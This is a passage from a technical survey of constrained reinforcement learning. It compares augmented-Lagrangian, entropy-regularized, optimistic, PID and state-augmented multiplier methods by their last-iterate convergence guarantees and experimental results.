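Dual descent never settled on this problem because the dual function has a kink at λ = 1. The maximum of the augmented Lagrangian near that point is 0.3 + (1 − λ)²/(2β), a parabola with the same minimum. Rockafellar explains this smoothing in general. The method of multipliers is a case of the proximal point algorithm, which he studies in a companion paper, *Monotone Operators and the Proximal Point Algorithm* (1976). Applied to the dual function D, each update chooses the μ ≥ 0 that minimizes

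D(μ) + (μ − λ)²/(2β).

The second term keeps the new multiplier close to the old one, and a larger β allows larger changes. Under suitable conditions, each update multiplies the error by at most a constant less than 1, and for large β this constant is roughly proportional to 1/β.

### A price that depends on the policy

These calculations favor a large β, but they assume that the agent can maximize the augmented Lagrangian, which is harder than maximizing the ordinary one. The ordinary Lagrangian is the expected sum of a fixed per-step reward function, but no such function sums to the quadratic penalty, because the penalty applies to the policy's total expected cost.

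Its gradient is still simple. It is the policy gradient for the reward r − pc with the effective price

p = max(0, λ + β(V_c(π) − d)).

Lu and colleagues call the resulting reward a pseudo-reward. It changes whenever the policy's cost changes. The Bellman equation relates a state's value to the values of its successor states under a fixed reward, so it no longer describes the whole problem.

An algorithm that treats the effective multiplier as fixed will go back to switching between extremes. In the running example with λ = 1 and β = 2, the effective multiplier is 2 at x = 0.8, so the algorithm learns to choose "slow". At x = 0 the multiplier is only 0.4, so the algorithm returns to "fast". To avoid this, the policy has to change in steps small enough for the multiplier to be updated along the way.

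With small steps, the changing price supplies the friction that ordinary primal-dual training lacks in this example. The log-odds of "fast" now change at the rate 1 − λ − β(x − 0.3), while the multiplier changes at the rate x − 0.3 as before. As long as the effective price is positive, the quantity H, which stayed constant under the ordinary updates, changes at the rate

H' = −β(x − 0.3)².

So H falls whenever x differs from 0.3. With β = 2, each turn of the spiral near the saddle point shrinks the oscillations by about 96%. The effective multiplier resembles the proportional and integral terms of a PID controller, because the penalty adds a term for the current violation and λ accumulates past ones.

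Gradient steps may not find the global maximum, because the augmented Lagrangian is concave in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. The example with two doors showed that the reward alone is not concave in the policy. Under certain conditions, concavity in the occupancy measure still rules out suboptimal stopping points. If a better occupancy measure exists, moving slightly towards it improves the objective. When the agent visits every state often enough, this move corresponds to a small change in action probabilities, so gradient steps can find it. In a state that the agent hardly ever visits, the same move can require a large change in the policy.

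### A guarantee for the last policy

Lu and colleagues use this reasoning to prove a guarantee for the last iterate. In round t, their algorithm finds a policy whose augmented Lagrangian is within ε_t of the maximum, where ε_t shrinks like 1/t², and then takes the halved multiplier step. The first theorem assumes an oracle, meaning a solver that supplies policies of the required accuracy. After on the order of 1/ε² rounds, the last policy's reward is within order ε of the optimal reward, and the policy exceeds any budget by at most order ε.

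The proof rewrites the problem in terms of occupancy measures, where adding the slack turns the budget constraints into linear equations. The policy found in each round has an occupancy measure with the same objective value, so standard theory for concave problems with linear constraints applies. The algorithm itself only updates policies and never computes an occupancy measure.

For small problems where the policy has a separate probability for each action in each state, Lu and colleagues replace the oracle with projected Q-ascent. In every state, this method adds to each action's probability a multiple of the action's value under the current pseudo-reward, then moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. After K steps the error is of order 1/K if every state has probability at least ρ_min > 0 of being the starting state. The bound contains the factor 1/ρ_min², which is 441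 even when the start is uniform over 21 states.

Round t needs an accuracy of order 1/t², which takes on the order of t² steps. Over T rounds this adds up to order T³, and since T is of order 1/ε², the total is of order 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. Halving the permitted error ε can therefore take 64 times as much work, compared with four times for the earlier guarantee on mixture policies. These are upper bounds, and the running example converges much faster. Other last-iterate methods for small problems achieve better rates through regularization or optimistic updates.

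The second result covers log-linear policies, whose action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. Many state-action pairs can then share a few weights. After each step of projected Q-ascent, the algorithm fits the weights to the new action probabilities by a form of logistic regression. The total is again of order 1/ε⁶, but only if the features can represent each step with an error of order ε¹⁶. (The printed corollary has 1/ε¹⁶, apparently by mistake.) For ε = 0.1 and constants near one, that error would be 10⁻¹⁶, so in practice the theorem requires features with no representation error.

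Still, the method did well in small tests without such features. With 60 features for the 84 state-action pairs of the cliff world, it reliably converged to the optimal policy. PPO with ordinary multiplier updates performed about as well there, although it has no guarantee.

### Choosing the penalty

If the multiplier stays at zero and only the penalty enforces the constraint, the maximizer in the running example is x = 0.3 + 1/β, so keeping the excess to 0.01 requires β = 100. The augmented method achieves this with β = 2 and a few multiplier updates.

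Large penalties make the objective steep in some directions but not in others, which optimization researchers call ill-conditioning. Gradient steps of size η on x overshoot by more each time if ηβ exceeds 2, so β = 100 requires η below 0.02. In a larger problem, steps this small slow learning in directions that change the reward but not the cost. In Lu and colleagues' analysis, the bound on how fast the gradient can change grows linearly with β, and the number of policy steps per round grows with it.

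*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) shows for a related objective that the penalty adds curvature near the constraint boundary, along directions that change the cost, but adds none once the cost is more than λ/β below the limit.

Some methods raise β during training. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), which trains an agent partly inside a learned model of its environment, multiplies β by a constant greater than 1 at every optimization step. The penalty therefore never weakens, even if it is no longer needed.

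Errors in cost estimates also limit the benefit of a large β. Suppose the agent in the running example maximizes L_β exactly but estimates the cost for the multiplier update from ten random choices, as in the earlier calculation. With the halved step, an estimation error of δ changes λ by βδ/2, unless e reaches its lower limit, and shifts the next x by δ/2 in the opposite direction. With β = 2, x varies around 0.3 in the long run with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and λ varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Raising β to 20 only reduces the standard deviation of x to about 0.06, and it increases that of λ to more than 1.

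*CSPO* (2026) makes the related criticism that using one parameter for both the penalty and the multiplier step can cause rapid multiplier growth and oscillation in deep reinforcement learning, so the parameter often needs tuning for each task. A separate, smaller multiplier step reduces the effect of noise. With β = 2 and a step of β/10, the standard deviation of x falls to about 0.03, but each update removes only a tenth of the remaining error.

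### Deep networks

Researchers used augmented Lagrangians in deep reinforcement learning before they had a theory to support them. Lu and colleagues cite two examples without guarantees, a 2021 method by Jingqi Li and colleagues and APPO, a 2023 variant of PPO by Juntao Dai and colleagues. Adrian Müller and colleagues analysed an augmented method in 2023, but it relies on dynamic programming and requires too much computation for large problems.

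Lu and colleagues' deep RL version differs from the method their theorem covers. It makes a fixed number of policy updates per round instead of updating until it reaches a set accuracy, estimates costs from sampled episodes, and tunes the multiplier's step size separately from β. They tested two variants on three Safety-Gymnasium velocity tasks with a cost limit of 25. One updates the policy with PPO and the other with SPMA, a newer policy-gradient method. The baselines were PPO with ordinary multiplier updates and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which solves a local approximation of the constrained problem at each step. They trained each method for 10 million steps with five random seeds.

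The table gives the average return of the final policies, with their average cost minus the limit in brackets. A positive number in brackets is a violation.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented, SPMA | 3202 (−2.7) | 2933 (−0.7) | 1687 (−6.1) |
| Augmented, PPO | 3043 (+2.4) | 2934 (−7.1) | 1644 (−9.9) |
| Ordinary multiplier, PPO | 3224 (−5.0) | 3010 (−7.7) | 1675 (−6.6) |
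| CPO | 3011 (−11.3) | 2686 (+6.2) | 1683 (+3.9) |

Unlike the averages in Spoor and colleagues' study, these figures describe policies that a designer could deploy. They do not show an advantage over ordinary multiplier updates, which had the highest return on two tasks and met the limit on average in all three. Lu and colleagues claim only comparable returns, but they describe the SPMA version as the most consistent at satisfying the constraints. The SPMA version's worst seeds exceeded the limit by 7.2 on Ant and 1.9 on HalfCheetah. With ordinary updates, the worst seeds stayed within the limit on both tasks and exceeded it by 7.7 on Hopper. CPO was much less reliable, exceeding the limit by 68.6 in the worst case, though Lu and colleagues gave it fixed settings while tuning the other methods.

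In the tests with different penalties, performance was generally stable for the smaller values of β, down to 0.0001. At that value, a cost 10 above the limit raises the effective multiplier by only 0.001, so the method is close to an ordinary primal-dual one. The penalty may therefore matter little on these tasks, which would fit the earlier suggestion that large problems can have many policies with costs near the limit.

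Another deep method shows how much depends on the exact form of the penalty. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, subtract (β/2) max(0, V_c(π) − d)² from the ordinary Lagrangian, so the penalty applies only above the budget. They state that for β above a finite threshold and λ near λ*, any feasible policy at which the gradient vanishes satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the constrained problem. The running example contradicts this. At λ = 1, their objective is

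0.3 − (β/2) max(0, x − 0.3)²,

which is 0.3 for every x from 0 to 0.3, including "always slow". The proof chooses the slack that minimizes the squared term and overlooks its effect on the term with λ. Their penalty rules out the infeasible policies but leaves the overly cautious ones tied with the optimum.

Training can still work if the multiplier approaches 1 from below, because for λ < 1 the maximizer is the same as with the standard penalty. But just above 1, the maximizer jumps to x = 0. The convergence theorem does not establish whether training works here, because it assumes that the idealized training process can only settle where the policy is feasible and complementary slackness holds. Ding, Gao and colleagues report better safety and reward than comparable methods on simulated robots, and a higher success rate on a real gear-assembly task.

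More fundamentally, the argument that L_β has the right maximizers relies on strong duality, which can fail when a deep network can represent only some policies. Even if the right maximizer exists, gradient steps on the network's weights may stop at a local maximum, because a small change in the occupancy measure may not correspond to any small change in the weights.

### A multiplier for every state

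A CMDP limits the average cost over starting states, so a policy can meet the limit while being dangerous from some of them. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues apply the augmented method to a stricter problem, where the expected discounted cost V_c(s) must stay within the limit from every possible starting state s. Each state then needs its own multiplier λ(s), which a neural network outputs.

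Earlier multiplier networks adjusted their weights by gradient ascent on the violations, and training oscillated. A change intended for one state also changes the multipliers of similar states, so the network can raise the price of safe states near a hazard. As the policy changes and the agent visits different states, the network can also forget that a place is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues instead compute the target that the augmented method prescribes for each sampled state,

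max(0, λ(s) + β(V_c(s) − d)),

and train the network to predict it. They raise β by 1% whenever the violation is large relative to 1/β, up to a maximum of 5.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds, using soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses past experience and rewards randomness. Training was much steadier than with an earlier multiplier network, and the method had the best overall balance of return and cost among the eight algorithms compared. An adaptation of APPO and a PID controller also reduced the oscillations, but often lowered return. When they kept the penalty but went back to gradient ascent for the network, the oscillations increased, so the penalty alone does not explain the improvement.

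The learned multipliers are also informative. In a navigation task, they were high inside obstacles, and when the agent moved faster, they rose around the obstacles, where it would need room to brake.

The theory for this method is weaker than the theory for a CMDP. Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that every limit point of the policies is optimal, but they assume that the reward is concave and the cost convex in the policy itself. They explain that the usual reformulation in terms of occupancy measures is difficult with infinitely many constraints. They also assume that the network fits its targets exactly, but in the experiments it takes five small gradient steps per update.

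The proof also needs an optimal multiplier to exist, which is not guaranteed in the strictest version of the problem, where every unsafe step costs 1 and the limit is zero. No policy can stay strictly below zero, so Slater's condition fails. The experiments used a limit of 0.1, so the condition holds wherever some policy stays strictly below that limit.

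## Regularized, optimistic and damped updates

An augmented Lagrangian breaks the ties at λ* with a penalty on the policy's total expected cost, but this penalty does not fit into a Bellman equation. An entropy bonus also breaks the ties, and it is a sum over steps, like the reward. The entropy of a policy in state s is −Σ_a π(a|s) ln π(a|s). It is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest, at ln|A|, if all |A| actions are equally likely. Entropy regularization adds τ times the discounted average of this entropy to the Lagrangian, where τ > 0 sets its strength. A "soft" Bellman equation then holds, in which a state's value is τ ln Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ) instead of the largest action value Q(s,a).

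### How entropy singles out a policy

In the running example, the regularized Lagrangian is

x + λ(0.3 − x) − τ[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)].

Setting its derivative to zero gives ln(x/(1 − x)) = (1 − λ)/τ, so the only maximizer is

x = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − λ)/τ)).

At λ = 1, the two actions have equal penalized rewards, so the bonus alone determines the policy and x = 0.5. Raising the multiplier slightly, to λ = 1 + τ ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 1 + 0.847τ, gives x = 0.3. An agent that knows only τ and this multiplier can therefore recover the right policy.

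We saw earlier that no multiplier makes a randomized optimum the unique maximizer when each action has a fixed reward. Entropy regularization adds a bonus of −τ ln π(a|s) to the reward for action a. This bonus grows as the action becomes rarer, so the agent has a reason to keep choosing both actions.

The dual function becomes

D_τ(λ) = 0.3λ + τ ln(1 + exp((1 − λ)/τ)).

Its slope is still the unused budget, 0.3 − x, but it now rises smoothly from about −0.7 to about 0.3 instead of jumping at λ = 1.

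The monitoring problem shows the effect more strikingly. At λ1 = λ2 = 1 every policy has the same Lagrangian, so the bonus alone decides. Each place offers two actions, and the policy with the most entropy chooses each with probability 1/2, which happens to be the optimal policy. Unlike the mixture that the augmented Lagrangian leaves tied with the optimum, this policy visits both regions in every long run. (Other required shares of time would need other multipliers.)

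### Sensitivity against bias

A small τ keeps the bonus from changing the problem much, but it makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the multiplier. Near x = 0.3, an error of δ changes x by about 0.21δ/τ. If the multiplier is 0.05 too low, x is about 0.41 at τ = 0.1 and about 0.98 at τ = 0.01. Very weak regularization therefore nearly restores the kink.

Strong regularization can also make the policy suboptimal. The running example does not show this, because the budget alone determines x there. If we add the action "medium" again, with reward 0.6 and cost 0.3, the optimal policy always chooses it. With τ = 0.1, however, the regularized optimum chooses "medium" only 91.6% of the time, "slow" 5.9% and "fast" 2.5%. This policy still costs 0.3, since the bonus does not change the constraint, but its reward is 0.575 instead of 0.6.

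The loss has a simple bound. Let π*_τ be the regularized optimum and H(π) the discounted average entropy. Then

V_r(π*) ≤ V_r(π*) + τH(π*) ≤ V_r(π*_τ) + τH(π*_τ) ≤ V_r(π*_τ) + τ ln|A|.

For the three actions at τ = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 0.11, about four times the actual loss.

### Dual descent without the kink

A smooth dual function lets dual descent converge. Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, prove this for policies with a separate probability for each action in each state. They assume that every policy spends some minimum share of its time in every state, which holds if any state can be the starting state. The Lagrangian of a policy at distance δ from the maximizer is then below the maximum by at least a constant times τδ².

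Because of this curvature, a nearly optimal multiplier gives a policy close to the regularized optimum π*_τ. Suppose D_τ(λ) exceeds its minimum by Δ. Since π*_τ is feasible, its Lagrangian at λ is at least that minimum, and so within Δ of the maximum at λ. By the curvature bound, π*_τ is then within order √(Δ/τ) of the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ. In the running example with τ = 0.1, if Δ is 0.0001, x is off by about 0.02.

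The algorithm has two loops. The inner loop fixes the multiplier and maximizes the Lagrangian by natural policy gradient, whose error shrinks by a constant factor per step under entropy regularization. The outer loop updates the multiplier with Nesterov acceleration, which takes each gradient step from a point extrapolated from the last two multipliers. The dual function's gradient changes at a rate of at most order 1/τ, so after T outer steps the dual error is of order 1/(τT²). The square-root conversion then gives a policy error of order 1/(τT). Choosing τ of order ε keeps the regularization bias within ε, and T must then be of order 1/ε² to reduce the policy error to order ε.

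For a single budget, Ying and colleagues replace the outer loop with bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible multipliers by checking whether the current maximizer exceeds the budget. This takes on the order of log²(1/ε) policy steps. In the running example with τ = 0.01, 13 halvings of the range from 0 to 4 bring x to within about 0.01 of 0.3. Without entropy, bisection would find λ* just as quickly, but the solver would then return either "fast" or "slow".

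### Regularizing the multiplier as well

Solving the priced problem anew for every multiplier is expensive. Ding, Wei and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), drop the inner loop and instead regularize both sides. The policy gets the entropy bonus, and the Lagrangian gets an extra term τλ²/2, which makes large multipliers unattractive to the player that minimizes over λ. The multiplier update becomes

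λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(V_c(π) − d)),

so the multiplier gradually forgets old violations.

In the running example, both changes act as friction. With very small steps, the log-odds θ of "fast" and the multiplier follow

θ' = 1 − λ − τθ and λ' = x − 0.3 − τλ.

Write x_τ, θ_τ and λ_τ for the point where both rates are zero, and let Φ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current policy from the policy x_τ plus (λ − λ_τ)²/2. The terms that cause the rotation cancel as before, and what remains is

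Φ' = −τ(x − x_τ)(θ − θ_τ) − τ(λ − λ_τ)².

Since x rises with θ, neither term can be positive. The product (x − x_τ)(θ − θ_τ) is at least as large as the divergence, so Φ shrinks at least as fast as exp(−τt). With τ = 0.01, each turn around the saddle point reduces the oscillation by about 13%.

As before, finite steps push the iterates away from the saddle point, so the step size η must be small enough for the damping from regularization to outweigh this effect. Near the saddle point, this requires η < 2τ/(0.21 + τ²), or about 0.095 when τ = 0.01. Weak regularization therefore requires small steps and also converges slowly.

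Ding and colleagues prove a theorem with the same structure. The distance to the regularized saddle point shrinks by a factor exp(−ητ) per update until it reaches order η/τ. To come within ε of the optimal reward and the budget, they set τ to order ε² and η to order ε⁴, which takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, up to logarithmic factors. The updates also keep every action probability above a small minimum so that the logarithms in the bonus stay bounded.

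Unlike entropy regularization alone, regularizing the multiplier makes the policy exceed the budget whenever the multiplier converges to a positive value, because V_c(π) − d then equals τλ. In the running example with τ = 0.01, the policy settles at x = 0.310. Ding and colleagues show that training with a slightly tighter budget removes this violation. For small enough ε, there is a margin at which the last policy is feasible and within ε of the optimal reward.

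### Recovering one policy from the final multiplier

Lu and colleagues combine these ideas with dual descent in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. In each round, their algorithm takes K natural policy gradient steps from the previous policy and then updates the multiplier, which has its own regularization strength μ. After the last round, it discards the training policies and solves the entropy-regularized problem again at the final multiplier. The entropy bonus gives this problem a single solution, so a designer can deploy the result.

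If K is large enough to solve the policy problem accurately at each multiplier, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² policy steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The slope of the regularized dual changes at a rate of at least μ and at most order 1/τ. Gradient descent on such a function takes roughly 1/(τμ) steps, which is 1/ε² when the regularization strengths τ and μ are both of order ε. If the multiplier is not regularized, the same analysis gives 1/ε⁴.

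This matches the accelerated method of Ying and colleagues without requiring every policy to visit every state. The proof bounds how much the maximizer's log action probabilities can change with the multiplier, and this bound is of order 1/τ in every state, however rarely the agent visits it. Lu and colleagues also prove that strong duality holds for the regularized problem, which Ying and colleagues had assumed. The standard theorem for concave problems still applies because the entropy bonus is concave in the occupancy measure.

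A second theorem sets K = 1, so the method alternates single policy and multiplier updates. This works because a small multiplier step moves the maximizer only a little, and one policy step closes a fixed fraction of the gap. The policy still lags behind the maximizer, and this lag distorts the multiplier's gradient by order β/τ, where β is the multiplier's step size. These distortions accumulate to an error of order β/(τμ) in the multiplier, which grows by another factor of 1/τ in the recovered policy. Keeping the total error below ε requires β of order ε⁴. Training takes about 1/(βμ) rounds, which is then of order 1/ε⁵.

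The algorithm needs fewer steps if it first solves the Lagrangian problem accurately at the initial multiplier, which adds only on the order of ln(1/ε) steps. Close to the maximizer, each policy step roughly squares the error instead of reducing it by a fixed fraction, so the total is about 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) steps. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1 and 2.75 for K = 2, and approaches 2 as K grows.

Lu and colleagues set β, τ and μ to 0.01 on the small problem where the unregularized primal-dual method kept oscillating. With one state and their policy step size of 1/τ, a single policy step reaches the exact maximizer, so we can calculate the run by hand. The multiplier rises from 0 by about 0.007 per round and is close to 1 after about 140 rounds. Within a few dozen more rounds, x settles at about 0.31. The remaining excess of 0.01 is the bias from regularizing the multiplier.

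Large problems need policies that share parameters across states. For log-linear policies, the 1/ε^3.5 rate still holds if the features can represent the soft action values with an error of order ε⁴. This is demanding, but much less so than the ε¹⁶ required by the corresponding theorem for the augmented Lagrangian. According to Lu and colleagues, a 2026 result by Mondal and Aggarwal achieves a 1/ε⁴ rate for more general policies with one budget, but requires a condition on the policy class that log-linear policies do not satisfy.

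### Optimistic updates

Regularization changes the problem, and the change has to be kept small. Optimistic updates keep the original Lagrangian and replace the current gradient g_k with 2g_k − g_{k−1}, which predicts the next gradient by assuming it will change by as much as it did last time.

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, demonstrate the effect on a game in which one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. The saddle point is (0, 0). Ordinary simultaneous steps of size η multiply the distance from it by √(1 + η²) each time. The optimistic steps are

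x_{k+1} = x_k − η(2y_k − y_{k−1}),

y_{k+1} = y_k + η(2x_k − x_{k−1}).

With z = x + iy, both equations become z_{k+1} = z_k + iη(2z_k − z_{k−1}). Its solutions are combinations of powers r^k, where r² = (1 + 2iη)r − iη. For η up to 1/2, the larger root satisfies

|r|² = (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2,

which is less than 1, so the iterates spiral inwards. With η = 0.1, a hundred ordinary steps increase the distance by about 64%, and a hundred optimistic ones reduce it by about 40%.

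The gradient in this game is always at right angles to the direction of the saddle point, so ordinary steps never approach it. But the gradient rotates with the iterate, and the change in the gradient points inwards. Adding that change moves the iterate inwards by about η² of its distance from the saddle point per step, while the finite step size moves it outwards by about η²/2 of that distance.

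For the same reason, optimistic updates need steps of a reasonable size. In the running example with η = 0.1, ordinary simultaneous updates widen the oscillation near the saddle point by about 15% per turn, while optimistic updates narrow it by about 13%. With η = 1, optimistic updates narrow it by about 85% per turn, and a turn takes only 11 updates. With η = 0.01, they narrow it by little more than 1% per turn.

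Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multiplier optimistic, while leaving the policy to a standard algorithm, does not guarantee convergence. In their example, the iterates cycle. With one optimistic player instead of two, the inward pull is half as strong on average, so it only just offsets the outward push.

When both players use optimistic updates, the last iterate provably converges to a saddle point for step sizes below 1/2. Because the multiplier is updated throughout training, the policy cannot settle on an infeasible maximizer, whereas an agent trained from scratch with the multiplier fixed at λ* could.

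The theorem covers updates of the occupancy measure, which practical algorithms do not perform, and it gives no rate for CMDPs. Ding and colleagues prove a rate for a second algorithm, which applies optimistic gradient steps directly to the policy. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per update, but the factor depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues point out that the constants involved may be unbounded. Ding and colleagues could not simply reuse proofs for two-player Markov games, because those games reduce to a small game in each state. In a CMDP, the optimal policy depends on the starting distribution, so the states cannot be treated one at a time.

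### ReLOAD in deep reinforcement learning

With neural networks, subtracting the previous gradient does not work properly if that gradient came from a different batch of experience. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both networks on the same samples. It also limits how far each update moves the policy. Without that limit, ReLOAD failed to converge even in a two-state problem.

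That two-state problem resembles the running example, with the reward equal to the cost and a budget of one half. ReLOAD converged with a table and, apart from some noise, with a neural network. The ordinary method oscillated in both cases. Averaging its policies worked with the table, but averaging the network's parameters did not, which is consistent with the earlier warning about averaging weights.

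On larger tasks, the oscillation is easy to see in the agents' behavior. In one task, a simulated two-legged walker must move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Ordinary training usually produced a walker that either lay on the ground or walked normally and ignored the limit, whereas ReLOAD produced a kneeling walk. Moskovitz and colleagues also show that averaging the training curves over random seeds makes training look stable, although single runs swing dramatically. Such averaging could hide oscillations in other published results.

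Moskovitz and colleagues compared the methods on five such control tasks with eight seeds each, scoring agents by reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit. ReLOAD had the highest average score at the end of training on all five. The baselines included a PID controller and agents trained at a fixed estimate of λ*, so the result also supports the argument that λ* alone is not enough. However, they selected these tasks because standard agents oscillate on them. They also tested an existing benchmark, where they found the limits extreme enough to avoid oscillation. There, ReLOAD mostly matched the alternatives and did better only where the constraints were hardest to meet.

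### What PID control adds

The PID controller that Stooke and colleagues proposed changes only the multiplier. Let e_k = V_c(π_k) − d be the violation in round k. In its general form, the controller sets

λ_k = max(0, K_P e_k + K_I Σ_{j≤k} e_j + K_D(e_k − e_{k−1})).

The standard update has K_I = η, no proportional term (K_P = 0) and no derivative term (K_D = 0).

With small steps, the proportional term damps the running example exactly as the quadratic penalty does with β = K_P. An optimistic multiplier is a special case of PID control, since adding up its updates gives K_P = K_I = η as long as the multiplier stays positive. This K_P is too small to damp the oscillation by itself, but a PID controller can use a larger one. The proof that one optimistic player is not enough therefore does not rule out PID control.

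The derivative term matters when the policy reacts late. Suppose the price to which the policy responds approaches λ with a time lag T, and measure the accumulated term per unit of time. Near the saddle point of the running example, the oscillation dies out only if

K_P(1 + 0.21K_D) > T·K_I.

A longer lag thus requires a larger proportional or derivative gain, or slower accumulation. If K_P is zero, no derivative gain is enough. This calculation ignores noise, which the derivative term amplifies, and it holds only near one saddle point in one small problem. None of the last-iterate theorems discussed here applies to a PID multiplier.

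### Comparing the guarantees

A guarantee for the last iterate also helps limit hard violation, which adds up the constraint violations without subtracting the slack from other rounds. If the policies converge to a feasible one, total hard violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller et al., 2024) uses this stricter measure and regularizes both the policy and the multiplier.

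The table gives the number of policy steps needed for an error of order ε, omitting logarithmic factors from the polynomial rates. The rates apply to policies with a separate probability for each action in each state.

| Method | Policy steps | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, accelerated | 1/ε² | Inner loop, every policy visits every state |
| Ying and colleagues, bisection | log²(1/ε) | The same, and only one budget |
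| Ding and colleagues, regularized | 1/ε⁶ | Analysed for one budget, minimum action probability |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log(1/ε) | Analysed for one budget, constants may be unbounded |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | No rate | Updates occupancy measures |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | Episodes of fixed length |
| Lu and colleagues, accurate inner loop | 1/ε² | Inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step | 1/ε⁵ | Final recovery step |
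| Lu and colleagues, one step, good start | 1/ε^3.5 | Final recovery step, accurate first policy |

Lu and colleagues list the regularized method of Ding and colleagues as requiring a starting distribution that covers every state, but Ding and colleagues state that their method does not need this.

These exponents are upper bounds, so a method with a worse exponent can still be faster on a given problem. Lu and colleagues compared most of these methods on two grid problems with 21 and 25 states, and their own single-step version converged fastest, without oscillating. They tried 4 combinations of settings for their own method and between 3 and 75 for each of the others, so they do not seem to have favoured it in tuning. But the agents computed all values exactly, and Lu and colleagues leave tests on large control tasks to future work.

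### When the objective has its own curvature

Some constrained problems have enough curvature without added regularization. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) use this in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* to explain why the last model usually does well in supervised learning, even without the random draw that earlier guarantees required.

A neural network's loss is often convex in its predictions, though rarely in its weights. Elenter and colleagues compare the network with an ideal model that can choose any function from a convex set of prediction functions. They assume that the main loss is strongly convex in the predictions, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. The Lagrangian then has exactly one minimizer at the ideal model's optimal multiplier, and that minimizer is feasible.

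If a network can approximate every function in the set to within ν, then at its optimal multiplier, the constraint values of every minimizer differ from those of the ideal solution by at most order √ν. The bound gets worse as the curvature gets weaker or the constraints get harder to satisfy. It requires smooth losses and constraints that remain independent of one another near the solution.

A larger network therefore makes it easier to recover a feasible model from the multiplier. This argument does not apply to a CMDP, because its reward is linear in the occupancy measure and so has no curvature. In the running example, even a policy class that represents every x exactly leaves them all tied at λ = 1.

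Elenter and colleagues tested the theory on the COMPAS data, where a model predicts whether defendants will reoffend and its predictions should barely change when the recorded gender or race is changed. The last model and a randomly drawn one had similar accuracy and constraint violations. The violations shrank by up to a factor of ten as the model became more flexible, but they did not disappear. In one illustrative run, at least one constraint was violated in 85% of the iterations after accuracy had settled, so a designer who needs strict feasibility would still have to check the final model or train with a margin.

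## Giving the multiplier to the policy as an input

The remedies so far produce a fixed result, either a stored mixture of policies or a single policy to which a modified training process converges. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep the ordinary Lagrangian and let the agent continue switching between policies while it is in use. Dual descent already produces the right average reward and cost over its rounds, so an agent that carries out these rounds in sequence achieves the same averages over time.

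Every change in the multiplier normally requires more training. State augmentation avoids this by training one policy π(a|s,λ) in advance, which takes the multiplier as an extra input. The method gets its name because λ becomes part of the state that the policy observes.

### Training and use

The designer draws multipliers from a chosen range, and the agent learns to maximize the penalized reward r − λc for each of them, using any reinforcement learning algorithm. The multiplier does not respond to the agent's costs during training, so the agent does not learn to anticipate changes in it. If training succeeds, fixing λ at any value in the range gives a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian for that value.

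During use, the network's weights stay fixed and the multiplier moves. It starts at λ_0 = 0. The agent follows π(a|s,λ_k) for an epoch of T₀ steps, after which the multiplier becomes

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + (η/T₀) Σ_t [c(s_t,a_t) − d]),

where the sum runs over the steps of the epoch. This is the usual update, with the average cost that the agent has just incurred in place of V_c.

The budget affects the agent only through this update, so the designer can change the budget without retraining the agent. In the running example, the same policy chooses "fast" in 30% of steps with a budget of 0.3 and in 80% of steps with a budget of 0.8. An agent trained only at λ* = 1 could not adapt this way.

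### What the theorem guarantees

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume that some policy stays strictly under every budget (Slater's condition) and that the cost of a step never differs from the budget by more than B. They also assume that the average cost of an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average cost, and that the policy maximizes the Lagrangian exactly at every λ_k. Then the long-run average cost is at most d with probability one, and the expected long-run average reward is at least

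V_r* − ηB²/2.

The loss is the same as in the bound for dual descent with a mixture policy. In the running example with η = 0.1, it is 0.0245.

The proof has to deal with random costs. If the average cost stayed above the budget by some ε, the multiplier would grow by about ηε per epoch without limit, as the telescoping bound shows. To rule this out, the proof tracks the squared distance from λ*, whose expected value after an update is at most

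(λ_k − λ*)² − 2η[D(λ_k) − D(λ*)] + η²B².

The multiplier therefore tends to move closer to λ* whenever D(λ_k) is more than ηB²/2 above its minimum. Slater's condition provides a policy π̄ that stays under budget by ξ > 0, so no multiplier λ with D(λ) within ηB²/2 of the minimum exceeds (V_r* − V_r(π̄) + ηB²/2)/ξ. This limit is about 1.08 in the running example.

The assumption of unbiased estimates is hard to meet because each epoch starts wherever the previous policy left the agent. A second theorem allows a bias that becomes arbitrarily small as epochs get longer, provided the dual function rises steeply enough away from its minimum that the bias cannot move the multiplier in the wrong direction. The constraint still holds with probability one, since λ adds up the costs that actually occurred. Only the bound on reward gets worse, by the size of the bias in the λ-weighted reward.

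Both theorems apply to the whole trajectory of an agent that keeps updating λ, not to any single policy π(a|s,λ_k). If a designer stops the updates and keeps the current policy, that policy is again an arbitrary maximizer of the Lagrangian, which may exceed the budget or earn too little.

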